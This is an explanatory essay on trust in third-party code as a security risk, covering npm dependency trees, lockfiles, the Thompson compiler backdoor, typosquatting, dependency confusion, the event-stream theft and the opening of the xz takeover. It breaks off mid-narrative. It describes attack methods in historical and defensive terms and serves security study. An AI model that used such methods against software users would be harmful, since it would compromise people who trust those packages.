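# Trust in third-party code as a security risk, and whether AI-assisted development increases it

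## What does a program trust when it uses outside code?

Most programs consist largely of code that their developers did not write. A web application may contain a few thousand lines of its own and borrow the rest, such as the code that decodes images, queries a database or encrypts a password. A dependency is code by other people that a program needs in order to be built or run. It usually comes as a package, a bundle of files with a name and a version number, which developers download by name from a public service called a registry. Each big registry mainly serves one programming language: npm for JavaScript, PyPI for Python, crates.io for Rust, and Maven Central for Java.

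Programmers have good reason to use outside code. In a chapter on dependency management on the website of their C++ library, Abseil, Google's engineers point out that nobody would make progress if every novice had to rewrite the same basic tools. They add the condition that the download must not contain hidden malicious code. If it does, the victim has suffered a supply-chain compromise, an attack that arrives through software or services the victim already trusts.

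AI tools now help choose and install outside code. A coding assistant suggests code to a person, who decides whether to keep it. A coding agent edits files and runs commands itself, including commands that install packages. A person may first see the result as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that someone normally reviews before the project accepts them. Whether these tools make supply-chain compromise more likely depends on how much trust an ordinary installation already involves.

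### One install command

Suppose a developer building a website types `npm install express`. Express is a popular web framework, and npm is the name of both the registry and the program on the developer's machine that downloads from it.

The program first reads the project's manifest, the file that lists the packages the project needs. The command gives no version, so, according to npm's documentation, the program normally takes the release tagged "latest" on the registry. It then adds Express to the manifest, by default as a range of versions. The range ^7.0.0, for example, accepts 7.1.0 or 7.9.3 when they are released, but not 8.0.0. The developer has now trusted the registry to match the name to the right files. The developer has also trusted the maintainers of Express, who can change or publish it, for both today's release and compatible releases they have not written yet. This is strictly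 trust in the maintainers' accounts, because the registry checks a login and cannot tell who is using it. Anyone who takes over an account can publish under the package's name, and npm's *Threats and Mitigations* describes compromised passwords as the most common attack on the registry.

Express has a manifest too. The program finds the packages listed there, then the packages that those require, and continues until it finds nothing new. The packages that a project names itself are its direct dependencies, and the others they bring in are transitive dependencies. For example, Express needs a package named debug, so every Express project depends on debug even if its developers have never heard of it (Ubuntu, *What are dependencies, and how do you secure them?*). *Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019), a study of the npm registry, counted 47 packages that Express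 depended on at the time, compared with ten for the core of Spring, a popular Java framework. A developer who uses Express relies on its maintainers to judge other people's code, and on those people to judge the code they use in turn.

A program also trusts the package files it receives. They may not match the code a developer can read on the project's public page, because npm does not require a package to have a public source repository, as Zimmermann and colleagues noted. Maintainers build the package on their own machines or on a hosted build service, then upload it. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with Debian, a Linux distribution that builds packages on its own machines from signed source. The npm registry keeps no authoritative record of how a package was built, so the program must also trust whoever runs the build service. *Supply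 chain threats*, part of the SLSA framework for protecting software against tampering, separates source integrity (the source is what its producer intended and has not been altered since) from build integrity (the package was built from that source according to the producer's instructions).

Solarin and colleagues tested how far an outsider can check build integrity. They tried to rebuild 34,005 packages from four registries using public information, and compared each result with the published file. Depending on the registry, roughly 53% to 87% of the completed rebuilds matched, even though the comparison ignored differences in timestamps, documentation and other details that do not affect how the code runs. Most of the mismatches had causes other than tampering, such as unrecorded tool versions and files generated by the build service, but an outsider had no automatic way to rule out tampering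 in the packages that did not match.

The developer also has to trust the network between the registry and their machine, but less, because the connection is encrypted and npm can check each file against a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the file changes.

Some packages have install scripts, which are commands that run during installation, before the program uses the package. According to npm's *scripts* documentation, npm passes these commands to the operating system's shell, where they can start any executable file, not only JavaScript. Their legitimate use is to compile code for the particular machine. A hostile script can generally do whatever the developer's account can do, which may include reading saved passwords and private files. However, npm 12 blocks dependencies' scripts unless the project approves them, according to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for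 npm v12* (2026).

Last, npm writes a lockfile, which records the exact versions it installed. According to npm's *package-lock.json* documentation, the entry for each direct or transitive dependency holds its version, the address it came from, its hash and a flag if it has an install script. Later installs use the same versions as long as they satisfy the ranges in the manifest. A stricter command, `npm ci`, stops with an error if the lockfile and manifest don't match, which is why *The package-lock.json guide* recommends it for automated builds.

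Fixing a dependency to one exact version in this way is called pinning, and it removes much of the advance trust that a version range requires. If an attacker publishes a hostile release of debug tomorrow, a project that locked its versions today will not receive it until somebody updates the lockfile. However, the hash only proves that later downloads match the first one, so if the first one was hostile, the project will keep installing it. A library's lockfile also does not protect the people who install that library, because npm resolves the version ranges afresh for each of them. *Pinning Is Futile* (2025), which simulates malicious updates on a network of 1.57 million npm packages, says that to change this, maintainers would need to upload their lockfiles with their packages and npm would need to take account of them.

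### Trust along the whole chain

Every party described here appears again for each package in the dependency tree. SLSA's threat model therefore treats dependencies as recursive, with each one having its own full set of threats.

*Can We Retain the Benefits of Transitive Dependencies Without Undermining Security?* (2025), by the programmer Laurence Tratt, examines the small program that produces Tratt's website. The program has about 1,900 lines of Tratt's code and uses 20 Rust libraries directly. Those libraries bring in another 161, so building the program means building 181 libraries.

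Tratt is troubled more by how trust passes down the chain of dependencies than by the number of them. Among people, trust weakens with distance. If a good friend vouches for a stranger, we think better of the stranger, though not as well as we think of our friend, and if the stranger vouches for someone else, we may give the recommendation no weight. A program, however, trusts a library five steps away as fully as one its developer chose, and a flaw in the distant library, deliberate or not, is a flaw in the program.

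The technical reason is that operating systems run each program in a process, a compartment that other programs can rarely break into but that has almost no barriers inside it. Tratt, simplifying only slightly, says that any instruction can read or write any part of the process's memory. If the website software handled passwords, any of the 181 libraries could search the memory for them and send them to somebody else. Zimmermann and colleagues made a similar point about JavaScript, where a third-party package has the full privileges of the application that loads it. Outside a browser, those normally include access to the file system and the network.

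Tratt considers several fixes and finds problems with each. A developer could refuse any library that uses Rust's "unsafe" features, which switch off some of the language's protections, but large parts of Rust's standard library use them, and a strict ban would leave almost nothing to install. Reading every library by hand is very hard to do reliably, and the developer must decide whether to start again with each new version. Experimental processors such as CHERI can divide a process into compartments, but Tratt expects them to be better at containing accidents in cooperative code than at holding back an attacker. Tratt concludes, with great reluctance, that building software from so many dependencies is "fundamentally incompatible with security", but does not want to give them up because they have made software cheaper and more reliable. Tratt hopes for programs made of isolated components,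 each with only the permissions it needs. One obstacle is that communication between processes is currently some five to seven orders of magnitude slower than communication within one.

I find the argument about exposure hard to fault, but it does not establish how often anyone exploits it, and Tratt concedes that secret attacks are difficult to count. Tratt's ratio of eight transitive dependencies to each direct one is also not typical of Rust. Arafat (2025), in *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?*, resolved the dependencies of 50 popular projects in each of ten package ecosystems. The Rust projects averaged 13.7 direct and 15.1 transitive dependencies, the npm projects 30.9 and 52.8, and the Java projects from Maven Central 5.4 and 74.9. Many of the sampled projects were libraries. A finished program takes on the dependencies of every library it uses, which may be why Tratt's total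 is so much larger.

Dependency counts also vary with the counting method. Arafat's Python projects averaged 6.1 transitive dependencies, while *PyPitfall* (2025), which covers 378,573 packages on PyPI, gives an average of 129.6. The second figure comes from a far wider set of packages, and it is also "non-unique", meaning it can include the same package several times if several routes lead to it. Any claim that one way of programming produces more dependencies than another has to use the same counting rule for both.

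A short calculation gives some feel for what a longer chain costs. Let p be the chance that a given package suffers a compromise within a year, and n the number of packages. One package escapes with probability 1 − p. If the packages' fortunes are independent, all n escape with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one does not is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 0.1%, the chance of at least one compromise is about 2% across Tratt's 20 direct dependencies and about 17% across all 181. The 0.1% is invented for illustration, and the result is nearly proportional to it, so at 0.01% the chance across all 181 packages is about 1.8%. The formula covers a compromise anywhere in the dependency tree, even one that doesn't reach the project because a lockfile keeps the bad release out.

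The assumption of independence is also wrong, because packages share maintainers. Zimmermann and colleagues (2019) found that installing an average npm package meant trusting 79 other packages but only 39 maintainers. If accounts are what fail, and each has the same invented 0.1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one of the 39 fails is 3.8%, compared with 7.6% for 79 independent packages. Failures would be less frequent but larger, because whoever controls an account controls everything it can publish. GitHub (2021), which runs npm, reported that attackers had used compromised accounts to put malicious code into the popular packages those accounts had access to. The 2019 study also found that a very small number of maintainer accounts would have been enough to reach most packages in the registry.

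### Code that arrives while the program runs

Outside code can also enter without being installed. A web page can make the visitor's browser fetch a script from another company's server, perhaps to measure traffic or show advertisements, and the browser runs it as part of the page. The site's owner has no lockfile entry for the script. If the other company changes the file, visitors can receive the new version without any action by the site's owner. MDN's *Subresource Integrity* documentation warns that an attacker who gains control of the outside server can insert anything into the file, or replace it, and so potentially attack every site that fetches it.

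In the 2025 survey behind Web Almanac's *Third Parties*, more than nine in ten web pages loaded at least one resource from a third party. Many of those resources are images or fonts, but scripts are among the most common types. A script can load further scripts from companies the site's owner never chose, which gives the page transitive dependencies as it runs. The median chain of such inclusions was three steps long, and the longest was 2,285.

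As a counterpart to pinning, the page's author can write the expected hash of a script next to its address, and the browser must then refuse to run a file that does not match. The check blocks legitimate updates as well as malicious ones, so it suits a fixed release of a library much better than a service that its supplier changes every week. It covers only that file, so a script that passes can still load others that have no hash.

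### Accidental flaws and hostile packages

A package can be dangerous because somebody made a mistake or because somebody meant harm, and the evidence and the remedies differ.

A known-vulnerable version is a release with a publicly recorded security flaw, usually an accidental one. Researchers can count these releases by comparing version numbers with published advisories. Zimmermann and colleagues did so with npm data up to April 2018 and found that up to 40% of packages depended on code with at least one known flaw. This figure measures only exposure, because a program may never call the faulty code and an attacker still has to find a way to exploit it. *PyPitfall* distinguishes packages whose stated requirements guarantee a vulnerable version from those whose requirements merely allow one. In either case, the usual fix is to move to a corrected release.

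A malicious package is a package or release that someone made to harm whoever installs it. If an install script carries out the attack, the damage can be complete within seconds. Normally no advisory exists yet, so counts of malicious packages include only those that defenders have caught. Updating promptly to the newest release may install the malicious code, and removing the package afterwards does not recover a stolen password.

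Pinning therefore keeps out a malicious new release, but it also keeps out the fix for an old flaw. Zimmermann and colleagues observed that a project with a lockfile does not receive the corrected version until somebody regenerates the file. If a study finds that some group of developers uses outdated versions, we learn about their exposure to known flaws but little about their exposure to malicious packages.

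Vetting means checking a package's code, origin or record before using it, and official advice on it covers accidental flaws more thoroughly than malicious code in some cases. HMRC's *Dependency management* rules, which the UK tax authority sets for its developers, require them to look at the number of contributors, the date of the last release and whether anyone answers bug reports. These are signs that accidental flaws will be repaired, but they reveal much less about intent. The UK Home Office also asks what protects a component from having malicious code inserted, and it extends its questions to transitive dependencies.

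The Google engineers' list includes questions about who provides the package and how hard it would be to write the same thing in-house, and it refers readers to a longer treatment by their colleague Russ Cox. The engineers admit to misjudging the choice between importing and rewriting "more often than not". They also describe an invented colleague, Alice, who wants to finish a demo before going on holiday. She downloads an open-source package, confirms that it builds, and persuades a teammate to sign up as its second owner, though neither of them has to understand how it works. Another engineer can then make the company's search infrastructure depend on the package, with no particular sign that its owners adopted it for a demo.

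## Why have programmers long warned against dependencies?

Programmers wanted reusable code long before they had much of it. At a NATO conference on software engineering in 1968, Douglas McIlroy of Bell Labs proposed an industry that would sell software components from catalogues, as manufacturers already did with electronic parts. McIlroy thought that someone who needed a routine for calculating sines, for example, should be able to choose among versions that differed in precision, speed and robustness instead of writing another one. Later warnings about dependencies came both from programmers who disliked this idea and from some who helped make it work.

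### Can inspection settle whether code is safe?

Multics was an operating system, sold by Honeywell, that let many people share one large computer. In the early 1970s the US Air Force hoped to use it at the Pentagon for people with different security clearances, and two of its officers tried to break in. Karger and Schell (1974), in *Multics Security Evaluation*, concluded that Multics was better protected than its contemporaries but still not secure. They also pointed out that a team of experts can show that a system has flaws but cannot prove that it has none.

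Karger and Schell were especially interested in trap doors, which are hidden changes that let an attacker back in later. *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002) reprints their earlier review of Multics security with a commentary, and describes how they planted a trap door in a routine at the core of the system. A caller who supplied the right 72-bit key could read or write any word of the core's memory. The routine behaved normally for everyone else, so ordinary testing would not reveal the change. They reported that the job took 18 hours of work and $80 of computer time. They planted a second, harmless trap door in the next version of Multics and confirmed that Honeywell had delivered it to the Pentagon. The review contained a hint about this trap door, but nobody found it until about a year after publication, when it produced an odd error during a security audit at General Motors.

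Karger and Schell thought the best place to hide a change was the binary, the machine instructions that a compiler produces from the source code people read. A change there leaves the source clean, but it disappears the next time somebody compiles the program. They therefore described a trap door in the compiler that would restore the change whenever the operating system was compiled, and would copy itself into each new version of the compiler.

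Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, read about this idea and built it. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) explains the method in three stages. In the first, he shows that a program can print an exact copy of its own source, along with any extra code it carries.

The second is that a compiler can hold information that no longer appears in its source. The C compiler is itself written in C. Suppose its programmers want it to translate "\v" into 11, the number for the vertical tab character. They write 11 into the source once and compile it. After that they can replace the 11 with "\v", because the new compiler already translates "\v" into 11. The number passes from each binary to the next, and someone who reads only the source will not find it.

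In the third stage, Thompson used this to hide an attack. He added code to the compiler that detected when it was compiling the Unix login program and inserted a backdoor, so that login accepted a password known to Thompson as well as the user's own. A second addition detected when the compiler was compiling its own source and inserted both additions. Thompson compiled this version, installed the binary and deleted the additions from the source. The source of both programs was then clean, but compiling either one with the installed binary put the malicious code back.

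Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself", and added that no amount of checking source code would help. The attack took only 99 lines of C and a 20-line shell script, according to Cox's 2025 history, *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security*.

Thompson applied his moral to assemblers and even to the microcode inside processors, so taken literally it is as much a reason to avoid computers as to avoid packages. David A. Wheeler's 2009 doctoral dissertation also describes a way to detect the compiler attack. Someone checking a compiler compiles its source with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the final binary matches the suspect one bit for bit, the suspect binary corresponds to its source, unless both compilers contain the same attack. This works only if compiling the same source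 always gives the same result. According to Cox, the Go programming language now meets that condition, so anyone can rebuild its official binaries exactly, whatever computer or earlier version of Go they start from.

These checks establish that a binary matches its source, but somebody still has to judge the source. Cox observes that "almost no one is checking the code". People discovered the known cases through side effects. An odd error revealed the Multics trap door. According to *Trusting Trust*, a programmer's notes on the lecture, colleagues noticed Thompson's attack because the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself. In 2024 an engineer found the backdoor in xz, a compression library, because it made a login service use too much processor time. Cox wonders whether earlier attacks of that kind went unnoticed.

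### Small conveniences and what they commit a project to

Chuck Moore, who invented the programming language Forth, objected to shared code for the sake of simplicity. Falvotech's *On Dependency Hell* quotes the rule "Do It Yourself!" from Moore's book *Programming in a Problem-Oriented Language*. Moore told programmers to write their own subroutines even where convention required standard ones. He anticipated the complaint that everyone would then repeat the same work, and replied that one programmer cannot solve the world's problems but may, with luck, write a good program.

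The blog post applies this to security. A program may use only a small part of each library, and a good compiler may leave the rest out of the finished program. A reviewer still has to consider all the library code, because another dependency might bring the unused parts back in by an unforeseen route. The post's author likes to write libraries from a published reference, such as a journal article that fully explains an algorithm, but concedes that this would not scale in a commercial business.

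Rob Pike, one of the designers of Go, offered a milder rule: "A little copying is better than a little dependency." In a 2012 talk on Go's design, he had given the example of Go's networking package, which duplicates a few lines of code for turning integers into text so that it doesn't have to depend on a much larger formatting package. Using that package would also have brought in all of its dependencies.

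In March 2016, the withdrawal of one small package from npm broke builds for most users of Node.js, the system that runs JavaScript outside browsers. The package, left-pad, added characters to the left of a piece of text until it reached a given length. *Our Software Dependency Problem* (Cox, 2019) describes it as a single function with an eight-line body. Popular projects including React, Babel and Ember depended on it indirectly. Its author, Azer Koçulu, had withdrawn it along with many other packages after a dispute over the name of one of them. Programs that were already running kept working. A lockfile would not have prevented the failures, because it records which file to fetch but does not contain the file. npm restored left-pad within hours and later restricted the withdrawal of packages that others depend on.

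The left-pad incident stopped people from building their software, but nothing was stolen. It matters to security because those people had been running code from an author most of them had never heard of. It may also have changed developers' behaviour. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the growth in npm packages' transitive dependencies slowed around 2016, even when they excluded all of that author's packages. They suspected left-pad was the cause, but their only evidence was the timing.

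Copying would have protected these projects from the withdrawal, and an eight-line function needs little upkeep. Copying is much worse advice for an image decoder, because a project that copies one becomes responsible for its flaws and may never hear about them. Vulnerability scanners compare a list of a program's components with a database of known flaws, as Cox explains, so they can miss copied code that isn't on the list. Projects that used left-pad gained a third option in 2017, when JavaScript added a built-in function for the same job.

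### Adoption outran judgement

Cox, who spent years on dependency management at Google and in Go, argued in a 2019 essay that programmers adopted easy reuse before working out how to do it responsibly. Companies used to buy compilers and operating systems from suppliers they knew, often with a support contract, and could sue if something went wrong. Open-source libraries came without those guarantees, but the early ones built up reputations. Installing a library by hand was also tedious enough that only substantial ones were worth the effort. Package managers removed almost all of that effort, so very small packages became worth publishing. One of them, escape-string-regexp, was about as short as left-pad, and 30% of the 750,000 packages then on npm depended on it directly or indirectly. Contracts and reputations had not kept up, and Cox thought programmers were relying on more code with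 less reason to trust it.

Cox proposes treating the decision as a matter of expected cost. For each bad outcome b that a dependency might cause, multiply its cost by its probability, then add up the results:

expected cost = Σ cost(b) × probability(b)

A problem with a dependency does almost no harm in a hobby project, so its probability hardly matters. But in software that must serve customers for years, a problem may expose their data or ruin the company, so it is worth spending money to reduce even a small probability.

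The formula covers one side of the choice. Writing the code in-house takes work, and the result can fail too. If V is the cost of vetting and updating a package, W the cost of writing and maintaining a replacement, and E the expected cost of failure in each case, the package is the better choice when

V + E(package) < W + E(own code)

A team can make a fair guess at W. The probabilities in the two E terms are much harder to estimate. For example, a developer has almost no basis for estimating the chance that someone will take over a particular maintainer's account next year.

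Cox's checklist gathers what evidence there is. The developer should find out whether:

- the documentation and design are clear, and the code looks careful
- the package has tests, and they pass
- its maintainers fix reported bugs, and have done so for some time
- many other projects use it
- it has a history of security flaws
- its licence permits the intended use
- its own dependencies would pass the same inspection

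After adopting the package, the developer should write further tests for the features the project uses. Cox also recommends calling the package through a thin layer of the project's own code, so that the package is easy to replace, and running it in isolation if it seems risky.

In 2006, Cox and Jeff Dean were building Google Code Search, which let people search public source code by pattern. The obvious choice was a popular pattern-matching library called PCRE, but Google's security team warned them that it had a history of memory errors. In one basic test, PCRE's search tool also ran 70 times slower than the fastest alternative. Cox and Dean first planned to isolate the riskiest part of PCRE, then to replace that part, and eventually replaced the whole library. They published the replacement as RE2, which other programmers can now consider as a dependency.

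A dependency also needs attention for as long as a project uses it. On 7 March 2017 the maintainers of Apache Struts, a framework for web applications, disclosed a serious flaw and released a fix. Equifax, a credit-reporting company, received an official warning the next day, but two scans of its systems missed a group of public servers. Investigators later found signs that someone had first exploited the flaw at Equifax three days after its disclosure. On 13 May attackers found the servers that the scans had missed, and over the next two months they stole personal information about 148 million people. Equifax did not know everywhere it was running Struts, and no check at the time of adoption would have fixed that.

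The checklist's weakness is the time it takes. At one hour per library, checking the 181 libraries behind Tratt's small website program would take more than four working weeks, not counting updates. Cox doubts that any developer inspects every new dependency, admits that he has done only part of the work for some of his own, and says the usual decision amounts to "let's see what happens". He therefore calls for tools that make evaluating a dependency as easy as installing it. Some now exist, and in the 2025 history Cox describes free vulnerability scanners and recommends running them daily. These scanners make it easy to find versions with known vulnerabilities, but they do little to help a developer judge whether a new release is malicious.

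### How many strangers does a package involve?

Zimmermann and colleagues calculated their 2019 averages, 79 trusted packages and 39 maintainers per installed package, from data on 676,539 npm packages, 5.4 million releases and 199,327 maintainers. They drew a graph with an arrow from each package to every package it directly required, excluding tools that only the package's developers need. Following the arrows forward from a package leads to everything its users implicitly trust, and backward to every package it could affect.

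In 2018 the average package had 2.8 direct dependencies, up from 1.3 in 2011, so nearly all of the 79 came in through other packages. Each of the five most influential packages could affect between about 135,000 and 166,000 others. Some 391 maintainers could each affect more than 10,000 packages, and 20 maintainers together could have reached more than half the registry. This concentration could also help defenders, since the researchers estimated that vetting about 140 maintainers would halve the average number of unvetted maintainers a package relies on. Vetting code would take more work, since reviewing one new release of each of the 400 most popular packages would mean reading over 100,000 changed lines.

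Those figures are out of date. npm held 4.9 million packages by October 2024, according to *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges in Open Source Software* (2024). *Pinning Is Futile* examined 10,000 popular, actively maintained npm packages and 10,000 GitHub projects that use npm, taken from lists with a cutoff of September 2023. Counting only what the finished software needs, the packages had a mean of 66 transitive dependencies and a median of 11, while the GitHub projects had a mean of 392 and a median of 150. A few packages with enormous dependency trees pull the mean far above the median, which suggests that the "average package" of 2019 was also a poor guide to the typical one. The newer figures cannot show whether trees have grown since 2018, because the sample leaves out obscure packages and those with no dependencies.

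*Original Sin of npm* (Robinson, Ikram and colleagues, 2026) studied a broader population, drawing names at random from a 2023 list of the whole registry and keeping 1,077,946 packages that were still available. About 61% depended on at least one other package, and 21.6% had a known vulnerability somewhere in their dependency network. That is about half the 2019 study's upper figure of 40%, but the methods differ too much to infer an improvement. Robinson and colleagues checked the specific versions a package's current release would receive, while the 2019 study counted packages that could reach any package with an unfixed flaw. The newer study also found that just 23 vulnerabilities accounted for half of all the cases.

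### Running code straight from the network

Many projects tell new users to install them with a command like `curl https://example.com/install.sh | sh`. The first half downloads a script, and the vertical bar passes it to the shell, which runs it. Critics object that the user has no chance to read the script first. The server can also send different scripts to different people, so a user who opens the address in a browser may see a harmless script but run a different one. Because the shell starts running the script before the download finishes, a dropped connection can make it run a command that was cut off halfway, with unpredictable results. Careful authors prevent this by putting the whole script inside a function and calling that function on the last line.

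The usual defence of piped scripts is that the user is about to run the project's software anyway. Dishonest developers could do just as much harm through an ordinary installer from the same website, and the encrypted connection keeps outsiders from altering either one. That is a good answer to the complaint about power, but it does not address the lack of a record. Go maintains a public database with the hash of every version of every public package, and Cox explains that the go command checks each download against it. An attacker therefore cannot quietly give one victim a different copy of an existing version. A piped script usually has no version number or published hash, so there may be nothing to examine after an attack.

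The same objection applies more strongly to third-party scripts on web pages, because the browser may fetch the code again for each visitor. A site can keep loading code from an address long after it has changed owners, as many did with polyfill.io in 2024. However, browsers restrict scripts far more tightly than operating systems restrict installers, and a supplier can repair a flaw on every customer's site at once. A site that needs only an unchanging library can host its own copy, but it then loses those automatic repairs.

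### The case for reuse

The economic case for sharing code is very strong. *The Value of Open Source Software* (Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou, 2024) estimates that rewriting the most widely used open-source code once would cost about $4 billion, while having every company that uses it write its own version would cost about $8.8 trillion. Companies would never actually spend that much, since they would buy some of the code and do without much of the rest, but the gap between the two estimates shows how much duplicated work sharing avoids. Nearly everyone now uses open-source code. Robinson and colleagues cite a 2024 survey that found it in 96% of 1,067 codebases.

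Security is also a reason to reuse code. Home-made code has flaws too, and fewer people are in a position to find them. Cox's checklist counts popularity in a package's favour because other users have probably already run into and reported many of its bugs. Encryption is the standard example, since a home-made version can pass every test its author thinks of and still leak the key.

However, software with many users may have few people reading its code. The encryption library OpenSSL protected a large share of the web's traffic when researchers discovered the Heartbleed flaw in 2014. The flaw let outsiders read pieces of a server's memory. Cox reports that the project had one full-time developer and about $2,000 a year in donations, and that an audit costing roughly $100,000 would have caught the mistake. Users notice bugs that make a program misbehave in ordinary use, but Heartbleed caused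 no trouble until somebody sent a malformed message.

Comparisons between third-party and in-house code are also lopsided, because researchers can count known flaws in public packages, but nobody publishes advisories for a routine that exists inside one company. A low count for in-house code may only mean that nobody has looked. Karger and Schell warned in 1974 that keeping a system's flaws secret does not protect it. Attackers have more to gain from a popular library, since a single flaw may expose thousands of targets. A company that writes its own code avoids that kind of mass attack, but it is no safer from an attacker who targets it specifically.

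Wide use protects mainly against accidental flaws. It helps much less against a malicious release, and popularity makes a package a more attractive target for takeover. The advice therefore depends on the size of the job, so a team has good reason to use an established encryption library but little reason to import eight lines that pad text. Cox recommends avoiding unnecessary dependencies and, when one is needed, choosing a small package with few dependencies of its own.

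Code can also be modular without coming from third parties. Building the go command involves 297 packages, all from the Go project. By contrast, Cox cites the kubelet, a component of the Kubernetes system for managing servers, which uses 1,581 packages from 137 separately published modules, many of them from outside its own project.

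## By what routes have attackers got into dependencies?

To tamper with software that people already trust, an attacker needs control of something between its author and its users, such as a maintainer's role or password, a build server or a web address. Attackers can instead publish their own package under a name that people or programs will mistake for the trusted software's name.

### Confusing names

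Typosquatting means registering a name that looks like a popular one and waiting for somebody to make a mistake. A developer who wants the widely used Python package requests but types "reqeusts" gets whatever package has that name, because the registry looks up the exact name it is given.

*Typosquatting in package repositories* (Edge, 2016) describes an experiment that Nikolai Tschacher ran for a bachelor's thesis to measure how often people install the wrong package by mistake. Tschacher uploaded about 200 packages with misleading names to PyPI, npm and RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language. When installed, each one notified Tschacher's server and warned the user that they had probably picked the wrong package. Over two phases totalling about two months, reports came from more than 17,000 internet addresses, including a few belonging to the US government and military. PyPI accounted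 for 15,221 of them, RubyGems for 1,631 and npm for 525. In 43% of cases the user had installed the package with administrator rights, so a hostile version could have taken over the whole machine.

The packages also searched users' command histories for other wrong names the users had tried to install. Some people had tried to install modules that already come with Python, and others had shortened a name, typing "scikit" for scikit-learn. Tschacher registered some of these names for the second phase, and they worked well. People's mistakes are regular enough for an attacker to collect and reuse. Wrong names can also come from a tutorial or, as *typosquatting in package managers* (2025) points out, from a language model that invents one, which is the basis of slopsquatting.

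Linux distributions mostly avoid the problem because people review packages before adding them. Edge notes that this takes a fair amount of bureaucracy, which open registries like PyPI were meant to avoid.

Dependency confusion works even when developers spell a package's name correctly. Many companies keep internal packages on a private registry and download everything else from a public one, but their manifests often don't specify which registry a package should come from. Packagist's *Preventing Dependency Confusion in PHP with Composer* describes how an attacker publishes a package on the public registry with the same name as an internal one and a higher version number. The company's tools then install the attacker's package instead.

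The security researcher Alex Birsan tried this on large companies in the second half of 2020 and published the results in February 2021. Birsan needed the names of internal packages, many of which were already public. According to SecurityWeek's *Software Dependencies Exposed Microsoft, Apple to High-Impact Attacks*, companies' build tools had often copied whole manifests into the scripts on their websites. Birsan registered hundreds of unclaimed names and uploaded packages that sent back only a username, a machine name and a folder path. More than 35 organisations, most with over 1,000 employees, ran the code, and three quarters of the reports came from npm packages. All the organisations had permitted security testing, through public reward programmes or private agreements. Microsoft paid Birsan $40,000, and Apple, PayPal and Shopify paid $30,000 each.

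A real attack followed the same route in December 2022. PyTorch, a machine-learning library, publishes a nightly test version, which at the time needed a package called torchtriton from PyTorch's own server. Somebody registered the same name on PyPI. Python's installer gave PyPI priority, so people who installed the nightly version on Linux between 25 and 30 December got the malicious package. PyTorch (2022) reported that it collected login keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder and sent them out disguised as requests to look up internet addresses. The malicious code ran only when a program loaded the package, so a ban on install scripts would not have stopped it. PyTorch's stable releases were unaffected. The project replaced torchtriton with a package called pytorch-triton and registered a harmless placeholder on PyPI to prevent a repeat.

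CNCF's *Repojacking exposed private repositories through supply-chain compromise*, an entry in a catalogue of such incidents, describes Birsan's findings as closest to negligence, because administrators could have configured their package managers differently. That seems hard on the administrators, since PyTorch's developers, who are expert users of Python's tools, were caught out by a default setting almost two years after Birsan had explained the danger.

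npm already had a remedy. GitHub's *Avoiding npm substitution attacks* (2021) recommends scoped names, which begin with the owner's name, as in @mycompany/foo. Only that owner can publish under the prefix, and a company can tie the prefix to its private registry. If someone then misconfigures a project, the installation fails with an error instead of fetching a stranger's code. GitHub adds that teams must not ignore the error.

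### event-stream: a maintainer accepts help

A well-known package is more useful to an attacker than a package published under a misspelling of its name. In 2018, someone gained control of event-stream, an npm package for handling streams of data, by offering to help maintain it. The package had about two million downloads a week. Its author, Dominic Tarr, had written more than 450 packages and no longer used this one.

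According to *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident* (Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues, 2022), a user called right9ctrl offered in August or early September 2018 to maintain event-stream and add a feature that someone had requested three years earlier. Tarr agreed and gave right9ctrl the right to publish. After some harmless improvements, right9ctrl added a new dependency, flatmap-stream, on 9 September. The manifest accepted a range of flatmap-stream versions, so when a malicious version within that range appeared on 5 October, anyone who newly installed event-stream 3.3.6 received it. By then right9ctrl had also released event-stream 4.0.0 without the dependency, so inspecting the newest release would have revealed nothing.

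The attack had a single target, a Bitcoin wallet called Copay. The attacker encrypted the malicious code using the description of Copay's package as the key. In any other project the decryption failed silently. In Copay, the code added itself to the finished app, where it looked for customers with more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash and stole their private keys. Copay first said that no affected version had reached the public, but npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018) reports that the company later confirmed the code was in versions 5.0.2 to 5.1.0.

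The attack was discovered because the malicious code used an outdated encryption function. On 29 October a developer reported that nodemon, a popular programming tool, was showing an unexplained warning about the function. Three weeks later another developer traced the warning to flatmap-stream and suspected an attack. npm removed the package on 26 November, 52 days after the malicious version came out.

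Reading the public source would not have revealed the attack. According to CNCF's *The event-stream vulnerability*, the files on GitHub looked harmless, and the extra code was only in a compressed file in the published package. Automatically comparing the package with the source might have exposed the change, though compressed files are awkward to compare because different tools can produce different output from the same source.

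Many people blamed Tarr for giving a popular package to a stranger. Tarr replied in *statement on event-stream compromise* (2018) that npm authors had long shared publishing rights, and that this "worked really well before bitcoin got popular". He argued that maintaining a popular package brings responsibility but nothing in return. He thought people's dependency trees probably contained many more packages like this, and suggested that users either pay maintainers or share the work.

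### xz: two years of patient work

The attack on xz used the same opening but took far longer to prepare. Lasse Collin began the xz project in 2005. It produced files about 70% of the size of those made by the older gzip program, and its format became widely used on Linux systems. Collin maintained the project almost alone, without pay.

Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) begins on 29 October 2021, when someone using the name Jia Tan sent a small, harmless change to the project's mailing list. More good changes followed. In April 2022 someone called Jigar Kumar began complaining that Jia Tan's work was waiting too long for approval, although Collin had already accepted four of the changes. In May another newcomer, Dennis Ens, asked whether a related project was still maintained. Collin apologised for being slow and mentioned that Jia Tan might have a bigger role in future.

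The complaints became harsher. On 7 June Kumar wrote that nothing would improve until there was a new maintainer and that the current one had lost interest. Collin answered the next day that he had not lost interest, but long-term mental health problems, among other things, had limited what he could do. He reminded the list that xz was an unpaid hobby. A week later Kumar accused him of choking the project. Ens said he was sorry about Collin's health and asked why Collin did not hand over one of his two projects. By 29 June Collin was describing Jia Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already".

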